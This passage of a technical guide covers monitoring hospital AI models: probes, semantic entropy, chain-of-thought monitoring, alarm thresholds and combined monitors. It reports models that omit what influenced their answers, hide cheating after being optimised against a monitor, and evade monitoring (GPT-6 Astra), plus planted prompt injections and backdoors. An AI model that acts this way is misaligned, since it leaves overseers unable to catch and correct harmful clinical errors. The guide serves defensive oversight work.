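A mechanistic alarm shows that the processing was unusual but not what was unusual about it. Attribution monitors at least identify an input. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) discusses a simple way to rank the inputs that may be responsible, which combines each input's attribution with the size of its shift, so that an input the model ignores drops out. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) instead tests which inputs are linked to a change in the model's error, but this requires outcome labels. Even when a monitor identifies the right input, a maintainer still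 has to find the cause. If "arrival mode" has become more important, for example, patients may have changed their behaviour or staff may have changed how they fill in the form.

When an alarm is unexplained, the maintainer can first check the case record for ordinary causes, such as an old laboratory result or a new model version. If there are none, editing the input may show which part triggered the alarm. For example, if the monitor flags a letter of 16 sentences, the maintainer can remove half of them, run the model again and see whether the score returns to normal. Halving the suspect part each time finds a single responsible sentence in about four runs. This fails if a combination of sentences caused the alarm, or if the shortened letter is unusual enough to raise one.

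Grouping the alarms can save work. When Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one model, the correlations between cases separated the two backdoors from each other and from normal cases. A maintainer with 60 alarms in three groups could start by reviewing a few from each group, before knowing what caused any of them.

Clinicians can also judge a flagged case without seeing the model's advice. If they disagree with the advice, the maintainer has a labelled failure and can start collecting examples for a probe. If they agree, the case still isn't always safe to add to the trusted set, which would stop similar cases from raising alarms. The advice on the letter about the sprained ankle was right, but adding that case would train the monitor to treat the signature as a normal reason for the advice.

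## Checking a language model's answers and written reasoning

When an outside company hosts a hospital's language model, the hospital usually cannot read the model's activations, so it cannot use probes or mechanistic monitors. It can still check the model's answer and, where the company supplies it, the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature above zero, and measure how often the answers agree. Researchers call this self-consistency. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) explains that the method assumes facts stay the same from one answer to the next while invented content varies. If a model names five different drugs in five answers to one question about a rash, it is probably guessing.

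Generating ten answers takes up to ten times as much computation as generating one, and ten may still be too few. If a model gives a different answer from its usual one 10% of the time, all ten answers will still agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

### Semantic entropy

A program can easily compare one-word answers such as "urgent". Longer answers may differ in wording but agree in meaning, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that uncertainty measured on tokens mixes the two. Semantic entropy, a method from Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, separates them in three steps:

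1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a smaller language model can judge.
3. Calculate the spread across the groups, *H* = −Σ *p* × ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers.

Suppose a triage model answers a question about chest pain ten times. Seven answers tell the patient to go to the emergency department, two recommend seeing a doctor tomorrow, and one recommends rest at home. Then

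*H* = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. If the program compared exact wording and no two answers matched, it would give 2.30 here, even though seven answers have the same meaning.

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups. If seven answers recommended rest and only one recommended the emergency department, the entropy would still be 0.80, but the advice would be far more dangerous. The grouping can also be wrong. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, so a grouping model that fails to distinguish "weekly" from "daily" would put a dangerous dose in the same group as the safe one.

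### Errors that the model repeats

A model with an entropy of 0 is consistent but can still be wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five answers per question. Wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.115 and correct ones 0.060. The AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same wrong meaning. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over four models and two sets of science and trivia questions.

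| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, because the researchers selected errors with a single meaning. The drop for the other methods is more informative because none of them compares repeated answers. A larger model may not help either. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between answers became much rarer with size, but repeated errors did not.

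Rewording a question exposes some of a language model's errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that at least one rewording corrects from errors that persist through every rewording. Detecting the persistent errors requires information from outside the model.

A second model can help detect some self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer when asked a question repeatedly. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That figure comes from one pair of models, and the second was much larger. When they tried several second models on one set of science questions, a large model from a different family helped most.

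### Checks against sources and a second model as judge

Another check compares the answer with outside documents. The system splits the answer into separate claims, retrieves a passage on each from a guideline or the patient's record, and asks a language model whether the passage supports the claim. This can catch an invented dose even if the model that wrote the answer repeats it every time it is asked. The check misses omissions, because they leave no claim to check. It also misses advice that matches the guideline but does not suit the patient.

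Checking an answer against source documents also misses errors in the documents themselves. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, describe how staff can copy a wrong diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like confirmed history. An answer that repeated the wrong diagnosis would pass a check against that record.

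A model judge is a second language model that receives the case, the answer and written instructions, and returns a verdict. It needs only one extra run, but it will tend to miss errors that it would make itself. Its reliability also depends on the question. Linzmayer and Elhadad had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge whether a text mentioned a particular sentence. On 100 texts, its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with a person's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. The question was about wording and the person had no clinical training, so this result doesn't show how well a judge recognises bad medical advice.

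### When written reasoning is evidence

A chain of thought can show how a model reached its answer if the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can complete a long calculation only by writing down intermediate results and using them later. If it has to adjust a dose for weight, then for kidney function, then for a second drug, the intermediate doses will probably appear in the text, where a monitor can find a wrong step. On an easier question, the model may compute its answer without the text and then write a justification. A maintainer can test whether a task needs the written reasoning by making the model answer without it and checking whether accuracy drops.

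Written reasoning is also evidence of what drove an answer when it names the factor, for example "the referral letter says routine". Not mentioning a factor is much weaker evidence that it had no influence. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Anthropic in which hints changed models' answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old. The article also cites later research by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so an omission does not make the reasoning false.

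### Misleading context in medical questions

Linzmayer and Elhadad tested how well a monitor detects medical answers that misleading information has changed. They added one false sentence after the answer options in each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence was either a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion such as "The correct answer is D."

They tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is hidden. The bare assertion misled all three more often than the fabricated claim did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in question 5% of the time without a false sentence, 21% with the claim and 49% with the assertion.

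The monitoring test used 1,153 of the questions, each with a false sentence that named no source. The monitor, a smaller model called GPT-4.1 mini, read the question without the false sentence and either the reasoning or the final response. It then scored from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. With guidance, its instructions also listed signs of such influence, such as a conclusion that goes further than the reasoning supports. The table shows the share of misled answers that the monitor caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

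| Text that the monitor read | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 46% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, response | 9% | 23% |
| DeepSeek 14B, reasoning | 18% | 41% |
| DeepSeek 14B, response | 18% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, response | 11% | 19% |

Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the guidance after studying the data they tested it on, so the results in the right-hand column are probably optimistic. Without guidance, the reasoning helped a great deal for one open model and not at all for the other.

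How often each text mentioned the false sentence partly explains this. Depending on the model and the type of false sentence, the reasoning omitted it in 2% to 19% of cases and the response omitted it in 10% to 93%. Misled answers were harder to detect when the text omitted it, with or without guidance.

Even the best-performing monitor would produce many false alarms in practice. At the failure rate of the earlier examples, 20 in 2,000 cases, the guided monitor's precision would be 14%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 65% of misled answers, and its precision would rise to about 40%.

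The monitor could also compare the answer with the original question, which did not contain the false statement. A hospital has no such version if the false statement is already in the patient's notes. When no false statement was present, the monitor barely distinguished wrong answers from correct ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.61), so a hospital would need another check for ordinary mistakes.

A further experiment examined cases where the model followed the false sentence but never mentioned it in its reasoning. The researchers took 40 such reasoning texts from the DeepSeek model and cut each one off at various points. They then attached each opening part to the question without the false sentence and let the model finish 30 times. The model typically chose the wrong option at least half the time once it had the first 35% of the text for fabricated claims, or the first 72% for bare assertions. The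 written steps therefore influenced the answer even though they never mentioned the false sentence. The experiment had no comparison with ordinary reasoning, so the late rise for assertions may partly reflect how late the model normally commits to an answer.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to describe such influences. They first had to find a way to measure whether a hint had influenced an answer, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint.

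Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 80 of 100 runs with a hint and in 20 of 100 without it. At least 60 of the 80 answers are then due to the hint. A monitor reads the reasoning and flags 48 of the 80. If all 48 are among those 60, it caught 80% of the answers that the hint caused. If it also flagged the 20 that would have occurred anyway, it caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%. In general, if *d* is the share flagged and *R* is the smallest possible share due to the hint, the detection rate lies between

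(*d* + *R* − 1) ÷ *R* and *d* ÷ *R*,

with limits of 0 and 1. Here *d* is 0.6 and *R* is 0.75.

They trained three open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters in three ways:

- Fine-tuning on examples in which a copy of the model, given extra instructions, explained the role of the added information.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its answer followed the added information and its reasoning said so, and penalised it when only one of these was true.
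- Letting the model write its own reasoning while a copy with extra instructions supplied a target for each token.

Three other models acted as monitors on 12 kinds of task. The score, from 0 to 100, was an upper or lower bound on the detection rate multiplied by how often the monitor correctly raised no flag when the model did not follow the added information. The score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor with the upper bound, and in 26 with the lower bound. The largest gain was for Mistral Small under reinforcement learning, from 46 to 76 with the upper bound and from 37 to 62 with the lower, while some gains were close to zero.

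Fu and colleagues say that the higher scores do not establish that the reasoning is more faithful to how the model reached its answers. They also did not test models under instructions to hide their reasons. The reinforcement-learning reward was highest when the model followed the added information, even if that information was misleading, so a hospital would need to check that such training had not made the model easier to mislead.

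Training on the reasoning itself is also disputed. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising a model against a monitor encouraged the model to hide its cheating. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. It sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

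OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests without instructions to evade. Most of the decline in these tests came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. One test examined whether a patient's stated opinion had influenced a health answer. Even when Astra's reasoning was as long as its predecessor's, the influence was harder to detect because the reasoning gave a reason that looked independent of the opinion. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better.

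OpenAI tested how well the models could control their written reasoning by giving them instructions about its form, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. OpenAI is still investigating what caused the increase.

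### How far to rely on written reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the original case for monitoring written reasoning, calling the method imperfect and possibly fragile but promising enough to use alongside others. Evidence since then partly supports them. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better on average than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and the best detection rates in the medical study also came from monitoring reasoning. This method doesn't require activations or outcome labels, and a clinician can read the sentence that caused an alarm.

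The first objection is practical, because the companies behind the leading hosted models withhold the full reasoning, as Linzmayer and Elhadad note. Without it, the best detection rate in their study was 32%.

Plausible reasoning can also mislead the monitor. Exame reports that in a security simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Neither the number of records nor the reason for the higher miss rate is public, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

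The method may also become less useful with newer models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more capable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar decline in monitorability in pre-release tests.

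The objections are strong enough that a hospital should treat suspicious reasoning as grounds for an alarm, but should not let innocent-looking reasoning cancel an alarm from another monitor. The hospital can measure what the reasoning adds by inserting false statements into copies of past cases and running the monitor with and without the reasoning. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes, and the model's host may change it without notice.

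## Setting alarm thresholds

Most of the monitors described so far produce a score, and a reviewer looks at a case only if its score crosses a threshold. A maintainer can choose the threshold based on how many cases staff can review or on how serious a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

### Starting from review capacity

Suppose reviewers at the hospital with 2,000 cases and 20 harmful errors a day can examine 40 cases a day. If 18 of the 40 alarms are true, there is room for 22 false ones, so the false-positive rate can be at most

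22 ÷ 1,980 = 1.1%.

This assumes that the monitor still catches 18 errors at that threshold. A maintainer who doesn't know the sensitivity can set the threshold at the score that 2% of recent cases exceed, since 40 is 2% of 2,000. This method needs no outcome labels. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of models for end-of-life care, similarly ties the threshold to the share of patients that staff want flagged.

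The number of alarms varies from day to day. If alarms arrive independently and average 40 a day, nearly half of all days will have more than 40. For 95% of days to have 40 or fewer, the average has to be about 31.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes projects in which the clinical team chooses a threshold after seeing the number of alerts, the precision and the sensitivity at several candidate thresholds. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) reports such figures for NEWS2, a score, based on six vital signs, that English hospitals must use for adult inpatients. The study used nine months of records from a Birmingham hospital and counted deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions within 24 hours of each patient's first score of the day.

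| Alert at a score of | Sensitivity | Alerts per 100 patients per day | Alerts per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 66% | 20.8 | 141 |
| 5 or more | 46% | 5.3 | 52 |
| 7 or more | 26% | 1.5 | 25 |

National guidance recommends urgent review at 5. Around that level, raising the sensitivity by 10 percentage points doubled the number of alerts.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

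A hospital that can change its staffing may prefer to start from costs. Let *M* be the harm that catching a failure prevents and *F* the cost of a false alarm. For a case with probability *p* of being a failure, an alarm is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If catching one failure is worth 19 false alarms, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. This works only if the score is a calibrated probability, which many monitor scores are not. For other scores, the maintainer can compare thresholds on labelled cases by their net benefit, which *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* uses to judge a liver-cancer model:

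net benefit = (true alarms ÷ *n*) − (false alarms ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

Here *n* is the number of cases and *t* is the threshold probability, such as the 5% above. Suppose a looser alarm threshold would catch 19 errors a day instead of 18 but raise 62 false alarms instead of 22. With *t* at 5%, each false alarm subtracts 1/19 of a caught error, so loosening the alarm threshold lowers the daily total from 16.8 to 15.7. With *t* at 2%, loosening it raises the total from 17.6 to 17.7. The looser threshold adds 40 false alarms for one more caught error, so it is better only if a miss is worse than 40 false alarms.

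*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends choosing the threshold *t* before the analysis, in discussion with clinicians and patients. It also recommends considering a range of values, because no single value will suit every setting.

The lowest-cost threshold may still produce more alarms than staff can review. At *t* = 2%, there would be 81 alarms a day, but the hospital could review only 40. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* criticises net benefit for leaving out such limits. A hospital in this position has to choose a threshold its staff can keep up with, and it can use the cost calculation to help decide whether to hire more reviewers.

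### The alarm unit

The alarm unit is the item that staff review once for each alarm, such as a patient, a request or a whole task. Staff at the Birmingham hospital recorded an average of 4.5 NEWS2 scores per patient per day. With the threshold at 5, Pankhurst and colleagues found 5.3 alerts per 100 patients per day if only the first score counted, 12.3 if the highest counted, and 37.6 if every score counted. If each review took an hour, these alert rates would require 1.1, 2.6 and 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 beds.

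The same problem arises when a language model works through a task in steps and the monitor scores each step. If a sound task offers ten independent chances for a false alarm, each at a 5% rate, the rate per task is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40%.

A monitor's false alarm rate per step doesn't determine the share of tasks that have a false alarm. If each task has ten steps and the monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of steps, that share would be 5% if the false alarms always occurred together in the same tasks, and 50% if no task ever had more than one.

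The maintainer can avoid guessing about dependence by calibrating on whole tasks, using the most suspicious score from each sound task to set the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model answers. Its simpler method applies the conformal p-value rule to whole answers. With 199 sound answers and a 5% target, at most 9 of them may set off an alarm. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate below the target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but catches fewer failures.

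On mathematics problems, both versions kept to their false-alarm targets and flagged wrong answers about halfway through, on average. The share of wrong answers they caught depended on the score. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, they caught over 90% of one model's wrong answers using scores from a separate checking model, and about half using the answering model's own token probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues also note that a single threshold doesn't account for any rise or fall in scores as an answer gets longer.

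Another way to limit repeated alarms is to silence the monitor for a time after each one, as Wong and colleagues did with sepsis warnings. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The model estimated each patient's risk of a critical event every 30 minutes and stayed silent for 12 hours after an alert. Clinicians did not see the alerts. Precision was 12% per admission but 4% per alert, and the per-alert figure is the better guide to workload. Silencing the monitor is also risky because a patient who gets worse during those 12 hours triggers no new alert.

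### How many sound cases a threshold needs

A threshold that produces 5% false alarms on past cases may produce more on new ones. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold so that the observed false alarm rate was at most 5%. The true rate was above 5% about half the time.

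To be more certain, the maintainer can set the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent sound cases. The true false-positive rate then exceeds a limit *α* only if none of the *m* cases came from the top fraction *α* of sound scores. Each case avoids that fraction with probability 1 − *α*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *α*)ᵐ. Keeping this below *δ*, the accepted risk of a bad threshold, requires

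*m* ≥ log *δ* ÷ log(1 − *α*).

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Sound cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

(Tong and colleagues give the same formula and the figure of 59, but swap two other examples. At 90% confidence, a 5% limit takes 45 cases, not 29.)

The minimum of 59 sound cases gives a very cautious threshold. Its expected false-positive rate is only 1 ÷ 60, or 1.7%, so the monitor misses failures that it could have caught without breaking the 5% limit. With 1,000 sound cases, the maintainer can set the threshold so that about 38 of them exceed it and still be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is within the limit.

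The cases must be independent alarm units, so ten steps of one task count as one case. Someone must also confirm that the cases are sound. As with conformal p-values, the guarantee does not cover sensitivity.

### The alarm-policy study

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined whether monitors with a high AUROC still work once they have a fixed threshold and a limit on false alarms. The study used four settings:

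- Models Under Pressure: does a user's message concern a high-stakes situation?
- LASR: will a small Llama model refuse a request? The monitor decides before the reply begins.
- AgentDojo: will a Qwen2.5-7B agent obey a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output? The alarm unit is a security case, which the agent attempts ten times.
- ST-WebAgentBench: will an agent fail a task in a web browser? The alarm unit is a task template, which covers several versions of one task.

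Gao set thresholds to limit the false-alarm rate to 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then applied them unchanged to test cases. The table shows the results for monitors that combined activations with text features.

| Setting | Sound units for calibration | AUROC | Caught at 5% setting | Caught at 10% setting | Actual false alarms at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.96 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
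| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 sound units, and even the 10% limit needed 29, so its monitors raised no alarms. Gao had chosen to require at least 80% detection at both settings. No monitor achieved this, though a hospital might accept a lower rate.

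Another AgentDojo monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had the largest gap between ranking and detection. Its AUROC was 0.922, but of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction, it detected none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no failures at its alarm threshold. Suppose 3% of sound cases score higher than every failure and the rest score lower, which gives an AUROC of 0.97. With 100 sound cases for calibration, a 5% limit puts the threshold at the second-highest score. That score will usually belong to one of the high-scoring sound cases, and the monitor then catches nothing. In AgentDojo, the alarm unit widened the gap between AUROC and detection, because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts while the threshold had to allow for the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case.

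Other AgentDojo thresholds had the opposite problem and produced too many false alarms. At the 10% setting, three monitors raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of 75 sound cases (18.7% to 20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets therefore probably differed, and the certification method doesn't protect against such differences.

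The results also depended on the number of attempts. At the 5% setting, a text-only monitor caught 5% of failures with ten attempts per case, but 36% when Gao recalculated the thresholds for one attempt. The 36% figure is based on only 14 failures, and Gao did this analysis after the main test.

Gao qualifies the findings in several ways. Gao analyzed Models Under Pressure and LASR after earlier results on those datasets were known. AgentDojo had 38 failures instead of the required 40, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 sound test units instead of 29. Both agent tests used one layer of one model, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack. The limits on false alarms apply to the average over all cases, not to each group of tasks or to deliberate attacks. Gao did not measure the cost of reviews or the benefit of acting on alarms. The four settings are not a random sample, so they cannot show how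 often activation monitors fail in general.

### Why a probe can help without extra information

Gao also gives a short proof that activations contain no information beyond the model's full input. For a fixed model, the activations *A* are a function of the input *O*, so *A* = *f*(*O*). Any alarm rule *h*(*A*) is then also a rule on the input, *h*(*f*(*O*)). In the notation of information theory,

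*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0,

which means that someone who already knows *O* learns nothing more about the outcome *Y* from *A*. The input here includes hidden instructions, retrieved documents and any text the model has already written. A monitor that sees only the user's message lacks some of this, and a probe may then have information that the monitor does not.

The proof assumes that the text monitor can compute any function, but a real text classifier would have to learn from a limited number of examples what the language model has already computed. At the 5% setting, adding activations to the text features raised detection from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR, but did not help on AgentDojo. The text monitor for Models Under Pressure was simple and word-based, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

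Probes also add little overhead. In Gao's measurements, saving one layer's activations for them added no detectable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight.

### Combining monitors

A hospital with several monitors can raise an alarm when any one of them flags a problem, or only when all of them do. Suppose two monitors each have a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Under an "any" rule, the pair misses a failure only if both monitors miss it, so its sensitivity is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%, and its false-positive rate is about 2%. Under an "all" rule, the sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and the false-positive rate is 0.01%.

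| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 70% | 1% | 14 | 20 |
| Any | 91% | 2% | 18 | 39 |
| All | 49% | 0.01% | 10 | 0.2 |

The "any" rule produces 57 alarms a day, but reviewers can handle only 40. To stay within that limit, both monitors need stricter thresholds, which makes each less sensitive.

Real monitors also tend to miss the same cases. In this example, one monitor misses 6 of the 20 errors, and an independent second monitor would catch about 4 of those. If the second monitor misses mostly the same cases and catches only 1 of the 6, the "any" rule finds 15 errors instead of 18, but it may still raise 39 false alarms. Shared false alarms similarly weaken the "all" rule. *Agentic Security* (2026) notes that a second monitor that always repeats the first one's errors adds nothing, and warns against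 treating two prompts to the same language model as two monitors.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested combinations of seven monitors for harmful requests to a language model. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. When combinations were limited to a 1% false-positive rate overall, no pair under the "any" rule, which raises an alarm if either monitor does, beat the best single monitor. That monitor missed 153 of 344 requests, while all seven together missed 184. When each monitor instead kept the threshold that gave it a 1% false-positive rate on its own, the best pair missed 108, but its combined false-positive rate rose to 1.8%. At that rate the best single monitor missed 116, so most of the pair's apparent gain came from allowing more false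 alarms.

Language models used as judges are likely to share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they are related or both are accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. The paper attributes this to shared errors, although giving weak and strong models equal votes can also reduce accuracy.

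Monitors that use different evidence, such as a probe and a check on the age of laboratory data, are more likely to fail on different cases. The hospital can test this by counting the failures that each monitor catches and the others miss. It should then calibrate the combined rule on sound cases as if it were a single monitor. If there are too few cases for that, the hospital can give each of two monitors half of the false-alarm allowance, which keeps the "any" rule within the total whether or not their errors are independent.

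### When conditions change

The right alarm threshold depends on the model and the patients. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that predicted whether patients would deteriorate within 12 hours, with a fixed alarm threshold of 0.72. Deterioration followed only 4.4% of the time windows it scored, so a calibrated score almost never rose that high. The system raised alerts in 621 of 160,748 windows and caught 4.3% of the windows that preceded a deterioration. A threshold of 0.153, which the developers derived from the model's own scores, caught 35%.

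A small change in the scores can greatly change the number of false alarms because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution. Suppose the scores of sound cases follow a normal distribution and 1% of them exceed the threshold, causing about 20 false alarms a day. If a software update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%, or about 67 false alarms a day.

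Sensitivity can also change after deployment. Tweedy and colleagues chose a threshold that had caught 80% of critical events in past records, and it caught 73% in live use. The 95% confidence interval for the live figure was 64% to 81%, so the difference may be due to chance.

The maintainer should also track the number of alarms. If it jumps from 40 a day to 87, they should check for a new model version, a change in the patients or a real rise in errors. They should find the cause before recalibrating, since a new threshold could hide a real problem. A rule that always selects the 40 highest scores could hide one too. If a faulty update raises harmful errors from 20 to 200 a day, that rule will still produce 40 alarms, so the maintainer also needs to count how many cases exceed the old threshold.

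## How much monitoring information to show the operator

An operator with a minute to decide cannot study the whole case record, as a reviewer investigating an alarm can, so the hospital has to choose what to show on the screen. Human-factors researchers study this choice as "transparency", meaning how much of a system's reasons, confidence and predictions the display shows.

Displays can differ in how much information they show, what kind (a reason, a confidence figure, a recommendation) and when (at once or on request). Most experiments change the amount and the kind together. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, and in all of them each fuller display contained everything in the simpler one plus something new. If the fuller display works better, the cause may be the larger amount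 of information or the particular item added.

### The situation-awareness transparency model

Many of these experiments use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands what it means and projects what will happen next. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, describes the model's three levels:

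- Level 1 covers what the system is doing: its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers why: the reasoning behind the proposal, including constraints and trade-offs.
- Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen, and how uncertain that is.

For a patient with a headache, a triage display at Level 1 might read "Urgent: doctor within 30 minutes". Level 2 would add "sudden onset, with vomiting". Level 3 would add that the patient may deteriorate while waiting, and that the estimate is uncertain because nobody has entered a blood pressure.

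Chen and colleagues do not require all three levels. An operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its expected result. Researchers interpret the levels differently, so "Level 3" may mean a prediction in one experiment and a statement of uncertainty in another. This is one reason experiments based on the same model have given different results.

### What the reviews found

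Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. About half were military, and none concerned health care. The results varied by outcome:

- Accuracy improved in several experiments in which people accepted or rejected a system's proposals.
- Response times were shorter in some experiments, unchanged in another and longer in one.
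- Workload increased in only two experiments. In the others that reported it, workload stayed the same or fell.
- Situation awareness, which nine of the studies measured, either improved or did not change.

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency is promising where people respond to proposals or supervise a system and step in when necessary. The evidence was weaker where people only watched the system. Twelve of the studies used non-experts, mostly students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

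A meta-analysis by Rajabiyazdi did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. This is consistent with the review, because a narrative review can report that several experiments found a benefit, while a meta-analysis estimates the average effect and its uncertainty. Suppose five experiments find changes in accuracy of +12, +10, +2, 0 and −6 percentage points. Accuracy improved in three of the five, but the average change is 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 13. Transparency might help greatly in some tasks and do harm in others, leaving the average too uncertain to support a general claim. It would be more useful for a hospital to know which information helps with which decision.

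Where information appears on the screen may also matter. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control-room operators. In the first two, the researchers put information about automatic actions next to the relevant plant components, along with some dedicated displays and spoken messages. Operators reported less workload and responded faster to faults. In the third, separate displays showed the activities of a system that ran the whole plant. Operators then detected fewer abnormal readings and checked the system's information less often. The type of automation also changed between these experiments, so the difference may not be due to position alone.

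### Choosing between two vehicles

The most closely related experiments use a military task in which a person chooses one of two uncrewed vehicles (drones, ground vehicles or boats) for a mission. Most of the experiments below come from one group at the University of Western Australia.

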